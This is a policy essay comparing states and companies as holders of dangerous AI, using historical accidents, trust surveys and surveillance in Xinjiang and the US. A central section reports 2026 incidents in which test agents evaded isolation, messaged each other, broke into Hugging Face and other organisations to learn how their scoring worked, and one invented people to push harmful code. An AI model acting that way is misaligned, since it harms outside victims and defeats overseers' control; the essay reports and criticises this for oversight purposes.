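If a company keeps a dangerous model internal, criminals can't buy access to it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from unreleased models, so an internal model can still harm outsiders, who have no way to assess it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. A rule that only delays releases does little about a model already in use inside the company, and the American government's voluntary pre-release review may miss such a model too.

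Employees are often the public's only source of warning. One researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune (2026), he said that more senior employees were more worried, but that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals kept the companies building AI. Mills's sources, who spoke to her anonymously, had similar fears about executives choosing profit over safety. Anonymous warnings can prompt an investigation, but outsiders cannot easily check them, and a company can replace employees who leave.

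### Whom the public trusts

Surveys show no clear public preference between government and companies as holders of powerful AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Of these adults, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies. Among 1,013 AI experts the order was reversed, at 53 per cent for the government and 55 per cent for companies. These gaps are small, and the two questions concern different jobs, so someone who trusts officials to regulate AI might not trust them to develop or use it.

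Researchers at the University of Queensland and KPMG avoided that problem in a survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, published in 2023. They asked how much confidence people had in various institutions to develop, use and govern AI in the public's best interest. Governments and commercial organisations ranked lowest, and about a third of people reported little or no confidence in them. People had much more confidence in universities and defence organisations.

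The high rating for defence shows that answers depend heavily on which part of a government the question names. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found the same in 2018, when they asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI in the public's interest. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military, nearly the same share as for university researchers. Technology companies rated somewhat lower. The elected federal government, which commands the military, rated below them, and Facebook came last.

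Trust also varies widely between countries. In 2025 Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country 55 per cent did, compared with 89 per cent in India, 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece.

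## Accidents and loss of control under companies and states

Holders of dangerous technology often receive warnings before a disaster, and they usually control the first account of what went wrong. Two pairs of accidents allow a comparison of states and companies on both points. The first pair is the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl, run by the Soviet state, and Fukushima Daiichi, run by a private utility, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The second is the toxic releases from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which leaked anthrax in 1979, and from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Union Carbide held 50.9 per cent of the subsidiary, and institutions controlled by the Indian government held about 22 per cent.

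### Four disasters

| | Chernobyl, 1986 (state) | Fukushima, 2011 (private utility) | Sverdlovsk, 1979 (state) | Bhopal, 1984 (company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | A similar accident in 1975; tests in 1983 that exposed a fault in the control rods | An in-house estimate in 2008 of a 15.7-metre tsunami | Unknown | A fatal leak in 1981; a critical safety audit and newspaper articles in 1982 |
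| Time before disclosure | Nearly three days | Hours for the emergency, two months for the word "meltdown" | 13 years | None for the leak, but doctors lacked basic facts about the gas |
| Deaths | About 30 within months; estimates of later cancer deaths run from 4,000 to over 90,000 | None from acute radiation; one cancer death accepted for compensation; about 2,300 from evacuation and other hardship | At least 66; one insider's figure is 105 | 2,259 in the first official count; about 5,300 in later official records; campaigners say 15,000 or more |
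| Compensation | State benefits for millions of people, which inflation eroded | More than ¥10 trillion, mostly advanced by the state | A law on pensions for victims' families in 1992 | $470 million in 1989 |
| Reform | Safer fuel and control rods; a treaty on prompt notification | A more independent regulator; a shutdown of every reactor in Japan | None made public | Stricter Indian law; an American law on disclosing stored chemicals |

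At Chernobyl in 1986, a badly run safety test left the reactor unstable. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the control rods briefly raised the power instead of cutting it. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody had made the danger clear to the operators. Authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat about 36 hours after the explosion. The Soviet government made its first public statement only after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. That summer the government blamed the operators, but in 1992 an international panel of experts put much more of the blame on the reactor's design.

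TEPCO's plant could withstand a tsunami of about 6 metres. After its staff estimated in 2008 that a much higher one was possible, managers asked for further study and left the defences unchanged. In March 2011 a wave of roughly the predicted height flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The public knew of the emergency that evening, but TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" until May. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word. Officials had been too close to the company for years. In 2000 an inspector told the regulator that TEPCO had falsified safety records, and the regulator revealed his name to the company.

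The Sverdlovsk leak came from a secret weapons programme that broke an international treaty. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the leak, admitted the military's role in 1992.

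At Bhopal, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of gas over the city at night. The tank's refrigeration was off, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. Union Carbide blames sabotage, but its critics say neglect caused the leak. India's parliament then made the government the victims' only legal representative, even though the government part-owned the plant. The government sought more than $3 billion and settled for less than a sixth of that, or about $800 for each of the more than 570,000 people whose claims succeeded.

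The Soviet state hid its accidents longer than either company did, and for Sverdlovsk it had both a motive to hide the accident and a police force to help. The cases do not show that states cause more accidents. Bhopal killed more people within days than the other three disasters combined, though Chernobyl's eventual toll may be higher. Estimating the odds of an accident would also require knowing how many reactors and chemical plants ran safely under companies and under states, which cannot be learned from four famous disasters.

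Both state cases come from one dictatorship, so the comparison can't separate the effect of state ownership from that of dictatorship. The 1957 Windscale fire in Britain, a democracy, helps to separate them. A state-owned reactor making material for bombs burned for days. The government told the public and banned local milk within the week, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full report of the inquiry, which came out 30 years later. Britain was much more open than the Soviet Union about the immediate danger, but nearly as secretive about its own mistakes.

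Safety also varies widely among private companies and among government bodies. Another private Japanese utility, Tohoku Electric, built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea because a senior engineer insisted on it. The plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima was, and it survived. The US Navy has run reactors since the 1950s without a known accident that released significant radiation. The Soviet navy had several deadly reactor accidents, and an accident at a small US Army reactor killed three men in 1961. Strict training and a willingness to listen to engineers seem to have mattered at least as much as who owned the reactors.

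### The break-ins of 2026

Several AI companies had accidents in 2026 while testing how well their models could attack computer systems. Companies run such tests to learn what a model could do if misused, and they usually switch off some safeguards first. The most serious case involved OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face that led California to sue.

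Nobody had told the agents to do this. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to pass. They already knew how to produce the required answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would check their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, while a few refused.

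OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company missed earlier signs of trouble. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal system. The managers who handled the crash did not know what the other team had seen, so they had the system repaired and let the tests resume. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within a week.

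Hugging Face caught the intruders with its own monitoring and went to the police before publishing its findings. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know whose. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its role on 21 July.

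OpenAI therefore disclosed the break-in soon after it understood what had happened, but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs. It already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring when its more capable models use tools in tests or training. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold.

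Five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, the public learned that roughly 700 of its agents had attacked Hugging Face. People had previously thought only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The new figure came from outside investigators whom OpenAI had invited in: Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator of AI, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They spent six days at the company and took no fee.

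But OpenAI chose which dates and questions the investigators could examine, and had the right to remove confidential information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the incident. The investigators stand by their conclusions and say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing. American air-crash investigators do not have this problem, because the law lets the National Transportation Safety Board demand evidence from airlines.

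Outsiders kept finding more incidents after OpenAI (2026) said in late July that its review had found nothing else of the same scale or severity. Willison (2026) logs what followed in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. In September, researchers outside the company reported that OpenAI agents had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis, and that other OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software repository, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its sites and also found traces of OpenAI's agents. These cases may have been less serious than the one at Hugging Face, but the people affected should not have had to discover them.

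Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases since April in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic found the cases within two days and published them six days later, on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. Claude's instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open.

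The first search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while collecting files for METR. Anthropic reported it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after a much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as bad.

Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it said the three incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had played down evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed the worst case and gave the model, Claude Mythos 5, stronger hints that it was on the real internet, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The correction was against Anthropic's interest, which makes it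 more believable, but Anthropic gave the more flattering explanation first, when public attention was greatest. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work, under way since April, overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. The company paused outside tests of unreleased models and added software that can block a dangerous action as it happens. Testers must now check that the test environment is sealed and that the task has a solution.

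The disclosures continued after these measures. In October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to the US government. Willison quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. In July another Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Fortune reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

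Meta and Google said less. Irregular had tested models for both companies and says it notified every affected laboratory in late July. On 5 August, Meta confirmed a report by the news site The Information that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error. Meta blamed Irregular for the error and promised a full account after it investigated, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter to Meta that month, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such errors "unacceptable" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

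Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Google informed the companies but told the public only on 18 September, about seven weeks after it learned of the hacks, when The Wall Street Journal was about to report them. Google said the hacks did not need announcing because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures. Google's reasoning might be acceptable for a single harmless mistake, but the same fault at the same supplier had affected several laboratories, and each failure to disclose an incident made it harder for the rest of the industry to see the pattern.

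Most of these discoveries began with one victim, Hugging Face, which had good monitoring and noticed an intrusion. OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and its announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which seems to be how Meta and Google found out. If the OpenAI agents had picked a target that never noticed them, some of these companies might still not know what their models had done. METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent investigators examine the worst.

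### An accident at a government laboratory

A government body had a similar accident in the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, the agent invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of lasting harm.

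AISI's security team noticed strange traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The same day, they cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The institute published its account a week later.

| Holder | When it happened | Who found it | From discovery to publication |
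|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July | The victim, then OpenAI | 1 day after OpenAI made the connection |
| Anthropic (first three) | From April | Anthropic | 6 days |
| Anthropic (fourth) | January | Anthropic | Some weeks |
| Meta | By late July | Apparently its testing company | About a week |
| Google | May | Apparently its testing company | About 7 weeks |
| UK AISI | 25 to 28 July | UK AISI | 7 days |

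AISI was as open as the best of the companies and stopped the activity faster than any of them. But it was careless in one way that they were not, because it deliberately gave its agents internet access without software to monitor what they did there, whereas the companies had meant to keep their agents offline. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with weaker models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its staff's specialist knowledge did not prevent the accident, though it probably helped them recognise and stop it.

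AISI is also unusually open for a state body. Its job is to find and publicise dangerous behaviour in other organisations' models, so this kind of accident was useful to it as well as embarrassing. An army or intelligence agency would have few reasons to disclose a similar accident.

### Accidents that a state can classify

The public knows very little about accidents with modern AI inside armies and intelligence agencies. American civilian agencies publish lists of the AI systems they use, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to. The best-known military accidents involve older automated systems. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and, ten days later, an American one, killing three airmen in all. The software had misclassified the jets as missiles, and the batteries' operators had seconds to decide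 whether to trust it. The Pentagon could hardly have hidden these accidents, because two of the dead were British.

Near misses are easier to hide than accidents. In November 1979 someone loaded a training exercise into the American air-defence command's computers, and its screens showed a massive Soviet nuclear attack. American newspapers reported the false alarm within days, and after more false alarms in 1980 two senators published an investigation. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the system was wrong. The incident became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

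Secrecy can badly distort a comparison of accident records. Suppose companies and state bodies each have 50 serious AI accidents in a year, and the public learns of 60 per cent of the company accidents but only 10 per cent of the state ones. The public record would contain 30 company accidents and 5 state accidents, making companies look six times as dangerous when the true numbers are equal. Researchers could not correct for this without knowing both disclosure rates. The long list of company incidents in 2026 and the short list of state ones are therefore weak evidence that companies are worse at controlling AI.

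The distortion is probably greater for AI than it was for nuclear power. A Swedish plant could measure Chernobyl's fallout, but an agent that disobeys its operators inside a classified network releases nothing that a foreigner could detect. If the agent does reach a foreign network, the victim will probably take it for a deliberate attack. Hugging Face called the police, but a government that found an American military agent in its air-defence computers might retaliate, so the same mistake could do more damage when a state makes it.

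False stories are also hard to check. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had attacked its own operator. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and the colonel said he had been describing a thought experiment. That is probably true, but outsiders had no evidence beyond these statements.

Companies keep secrets too, through confidentiality agreements and selective announcements, but states can punish leaks more severely. A company can sue or dismiss an employee who talks to a journalist, while a state can imprison someone who leaks classified information.

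### Stopping in time

People who want governments to take charge of AI argue that only a state can force everyone to stop. Japan's response to Fukushima is good evidence for this. It took every reactor out of service, including those of utilities that had done nothing wrong, and had no nuclear power for almost two years from September 2013. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also halted work in 2026 after their incidents, but they decided for themselves when it was safe to resume.

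States are less willing to stop their own projects. Two of Chernobyl's three surviving reactors were running again before the end of 1986, and the last closed in 2000. After the Sverdlovsk leak, the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan and expanded it. There are exceptions. President Nixon ended the American programme of offensive biological weapons in 1969, but partly because he thought the weapons had little military value. A government that believed AI would decide its next war would find stopping much harder.

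Opponents of government control reply that officials would not know when to stop. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* quotes a policy adviser's impression in June 2025 that most of Congress did not believe AI companies' claims that they were trying to build superintelligence. Officials who doubt those claims are unlikely to look for the dangers of superintelligence.

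Government testing bodies have made important findings about leading companies' models, which weakens the claim that states cannot acquire the necessary expertise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that its testers had broken the safeguards of every system they examined, although the best-protected ones took far longer to break. In 2025 its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In July 2026, OpenAI cited AISI's tests as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long and complicated attacks.

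However, these bodies depend on the companies' cooperation. The British government set up AISI to test and advise, not to regulate, and companies voluntarily give it special access to their models.

A government that built frontier AI would have direct access, but the information would still have to reach someone with the authority to act. Besides her reporting rules for a national project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends letting both technical staff and the project's leaders call an emergency pause. She also recommends requiring the team to show at certain checkpoints that continuing is safe, rather than letting it continue until someone proves the work dangerous. OpenAI's experience supports the first recommendation, since the team that saw the warning signs in May did not make the decision to resume testing in July. At AISI, by contrast, the people who understood the test could shut it down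 within the hour.

An invented example shows how combining a company's knowledge of its AI with a state's power to stop it can work better than relying on either alone. Suppose a company notices 80 per cent of serious dangers in its systems but, under commercial pressure, stops work for only half of those. It then stops in time for 40 per cent of all dangers. A state operator that always stops when it notices a danger, but notices only 30 per cent of them, stops in time for 30 per cent. Now suppose the law makes the company report every danger it notices, and a regulator stops the work in 90 per cent of the cases where the company would have continued. Work now stops in time for 76 per cent of dangers. If the company hides half of the cases in which it wants to continue, that figure falls to 58 per cent.

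The benefit therefore depends on early, honest reporting. Japan's nuclear regulator could have demanded better defences at Fukushima, but TEPCO did not show it the 15.7-metre estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

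## Surveillance and coercion

A state has the authority to send police to shut down a lab doing dangerous AI work, but it can also send them to arrest its critics. This power to coerce is the main reason many people fear AI more in government hands than in private ones.

### The monopoly on force

In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the group of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in the area it rules. Private people may use force in self-defence, but the state decides when. The state may also lawfully imprison, tax and, in some countries, execute people. A company that did the same without the state's permission would be guilty of kidnapping, extortion or murder.

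The American economist Murray Rothbard based a case against the state on this difference. In *Anatomy of the State* he argued that, criminals aside, only the state gets its income by force, while everyone else must sell something or ask for gifts. He also objected to calling a democratic government "we", because it hides the distinction between those who give orders and those who must obey. Mises Wire applies this objection to AI researchers who want "us" to manage the technology's dangers. On this view, the researchers are asking for help from the organisation with the most power to misuse AI.

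The Mises Wire essay accepts that AI could also weaken the state. Television arguably strengthened the ruling minority, while social media has strengthened the majority. AI could give the police a national database of citizens, but it could also help citizens understand a bill or check a ministry's spending. The outcome may depend on whether people can use AI without the state's permission.

Leaving a state is much harder than switching companies, because an emigrant needs another country's consent. According to UN figures, about 304 million people, less than 4 per cent of humanity, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Some governments also stop people from leaving. In 2016 the authorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China, began collecting residents' passports.

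Many states seldom use their full power against critics, partly because repression takes so much labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could do much of the work that these employees and informants did.

### How AI lowers the cost of repression

Surveillance starts with collecting information. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes facial-recognition cameras in Chinese hotels, residential buildings and karaoke bars, and apps that alert the police when a Uyghur's phone contains verses from the Quran. Cameras produce far more video than anyone has time to watch, but recognition software turns it into a searchable record of who was where.

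Software can then use a face, number plate or identity number to link records about a person that are held separately by, for example, a tax office, a clinic and a vehicle registry. Together, a donation, a parked car and a phone signal can identify the organiser of a meeting, even though each may reveal little by itself.

Software can predict who might cause trouble by comparing people with earlier suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, explain why this works badly when dissidents are rare. Suppose ten people in a million are planning a revolt, and the software correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about ten plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a plotter. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more plotters. Anastasopoulos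 and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible.

They are right about precision, but the software has still cut the police's list from a million names to about 10,000. A government willing to detain everyone on that list doesn't need to know which ten are guilty, so the software's low precision does little to protect the rest.

Finally, the police have to act on the information. Suppose it takes 20 officers to follow one person around the clock, so a force of 1,000 can follow 50 people. If software tracks people instead, and an officer spends half an hour a week reviewing each person's record, one officer can cover 80 people in a 40-hour week, and the same force can cover 80,000. Officers still have to make the arrests, but the government needs fewer officers, so there are fewer people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

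### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

Xinjiang is home to roughly 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In 2014, after several deadly attacks that it blamed on Uyghur separatists, the Chinese government began a "strike hard" campaign there. The police later introduced the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' visits to homes.

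In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app that officers used with the platform. Officers had to record details in the app as small as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The app also sent them instructions to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided their front door or had stopped socialising with neighbours. Officers also searched phones for WhatsApp and other foreign tools. Most of the behaviour that officers looked for was lawful, and much of the sorting seems to have relied on simple rules rather than advanced AI.

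According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the detention camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of those flagged were detained. Researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more at their height. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China denies this and says that the camps were vocational centres set up to prevent terrorism, and that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019.

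Repression in Xinjiang involved people at every stage. The government advertised nearly 100,000 security jobs in about a year and sent officials to live with Uyghur families. This workforce used software to decide where to look. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a human in the loop among the features that make AI useful for repression, and a future system might need fewer people. But Xinjiang shows that even crude software can help a state with enough police oppress millions.

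### Whether surveillance reduces protest

Xinjiang has so many police that it is hard to tell how much the software contributed. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of facial recognition across China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and searched about three million government purchasing contracts for deals with 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They compared prefectures, administrative areas usually centred on a city, quarter by quarter.

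Police forces bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), facial recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. These purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. Forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs.

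Showing that the technology worked is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. They used 18 weather measurements, and whether other places had unrest on the same day, to estimate when local conditions favoured protest. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

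A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and cameras together cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the results arose simply because well-run prefectures bought more technology and had fewer protests.

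The estimate is a quarter, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. News reports may also miss protests, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors mostly allow reports of local unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from a larger dataset, which combines 136,330 protests with a map of cameras drawn from 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras by themselves reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a little further away. This suggests that facial recognition reduces protest mainly by letting the police find organisers early. But the finding is a correlation,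 and cities with more facial recognition may differ in other ways.

Surveillance works less well against large, angry crowds. In 2022 officials in Henan province turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such abuses fed public anger, and that protesters in several cities defied the whole surveillance system that November. Beijing dropped most of its Covid controls within weeks, then detained some of the protesters. In Iran, street cameras failed to make women wear the hijab or to prevent a mass uprising in January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. These failures are evidence against the idea of all-powerful AI, but they support Weber and Rothbard, because a state can still use armed force when its surveillance fails.

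### American agencies and commercial data

American agencies now use AI for all four tasks and buy much of it from companies. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar data from brokers, who collect it through phone apps and online advertising. In March 2026 a senator asked FBI director Kash Patel to promise not to buy Americans' location data. Patel replied under oath that the bureau does buy commercially available information and that this is lawful (FedScoop, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) notes that his predecessor had told Congress something different in 2023. Senator Ron Wyden called the purchases unconstitutional, while Senator Tom Cotton defended them.

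Immigration enforcement shows how agencies link such records. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir, an American data-analysis company, $30 million to build a platform called ImmigrationOS. That spring the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, was also seeking records from several agencies. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the records included home and work addresses that could help ICE find people.

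Palantir also made ELITE, an app that helps ICE officers choose whom to pursue. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that it compiles dossiers, maps where people live and gives a "confidence score" for the accuracy of its information. ICE officials told Loftus that new officers received the app before completing their background checks. The government has not published the privacy assessment that the law requires. In its public inventory of AI uses, ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes a more modest tool that extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records. According to the inventory's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* entry, officials first presumed the app was "high-impact", a label that brings stricter safeguards, but then decided it was not.

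Officers in the street can use Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. ICE and Customs and Border Protection began using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop. By the end of that year, ICE reported 51 uses of AI, nearly double its total a year earlier, and Customs and Border Protection reported 83 (Nextgov, *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*, 2026). The FBI's total rose from 19 to 50, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

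These totals are a poor measure of harm, since they also include harmless tools for translation and office work. Enforcing immigration law is also a normal function of an elected government, and nothing in these records resembles the mass detentions in Xinjiang. The greater worry is that officials could use the same tools against critics. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) examines court records from a Maine case about people who observe ICE's operations. The court records show that ICE's data on a person can reach the systems that officers use to screen travellers. Someone who watched an arrest might therefore face extra questions at the border months later.

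The public can at least learn about many of these systems, because federal rules require agencies to list them, but the lists have gaps. When DHS revised its entry for a tool that reads number plates, it deleted all the information about safeguards, which had said only that the work was in progress.

### Census records, COINTELPRO and the death toll

The United States has used harmless data against its own people before. When the army removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942, the Census Bureau gave it tables from the 1940 census showing how many lived on each city block. The tables were lawful and contained no names, but they showed the army where to look. That March, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census answers for the war. In 2007, the historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reported their discovery that the bureau had given the Secret Service the names and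 addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943.

People had answered the census because the law required it and promised them confidentiality. Congress broke that promise with one wartime act. A state's current data rules are therefore a weak guide to how it will use the data in an emergency.

The FBI's COINTELPRO programme began in 1956 as an operation against the Communist Party. It later targeted civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents spread false rumours, tried to break up marriages and wrote to employers to get people dismissed. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. a recording from its bugs in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. The programme ended in 1971, after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers. A Senate committee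 later counted more than 2,000 approved operations.

The FBI could do all this without AI, but it needed agents to listen to the recordings and write the letters. Software can now transcribe every call and draft a different letter for each target. A modern programme would have no paper files for burglars to steal, although an insider could copy far more files at once.

In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle. He called this "democide" and counted deaths from deliberate famine and forced labour as well as executions. He later raised the total to about 262 million, partly by adding a rough estimate of 50 million deaths under colonial rule.

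Many historians consider these figures far too high. Rummel collected published estimates of very uneven quality and usually chose a number between the highest and the lowest, so a few wild guesses could raise the result. He blamed Stalin's government for about 43 million deaths. The historian Timothy Snyder, using Soviet archives that had since opened, put the figure at six to nine million. Critics also dispute how many famine deaths were deliberate.

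Even if governments killed only a third as many people as Rummel first estimated, the total would be about 57 million, and no private company has a comparable record. But states have ruled almost everyone since 1900, while few companies have had the chance to kill on that scale. Rummel also attributed little more than 1 per cent of the deaths to democracies and concluded that unchecked power kills, which is a reason to worry about companies that hold such power too.

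### Companies that used force

The East India Company shows what can happen when a company has the power to coerce people. English merchants founded it in 1600 to trade in Asia, and it gradually built its own army. After it defeated the rulers of Bengal, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there in 1765. The company kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, and its net revenue in 1771 was higher than before the famine. Estimates of the deaths range from about one million to ten million. By the early nineteenth century, the company had roughly 200,000 soldiers.

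Rothbard's followers could reply that the East India Company had become a state, since it taxed and ruled people and owed its trade monopoly to the British crown. It had, by Weber's definition, but it also had shareholders, and private ownership did not protect the Bengalis who starved under its rule. If every company that acquires an army counts as a state, the claim that only states oppress people is true by definition and offers no reassurance about companies.

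British investors could sell their shares in the East India Company and Parliament could change its charter, but the people of Bengal could do neither. Many members of Parliament owned shares. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but removed it from power only in 1858, after a great rebellion. Famines continued under crown rule, and the one of 1876 to 1878 killed more than five million people. Famines on that scale stopped only after India became independent and democratic.

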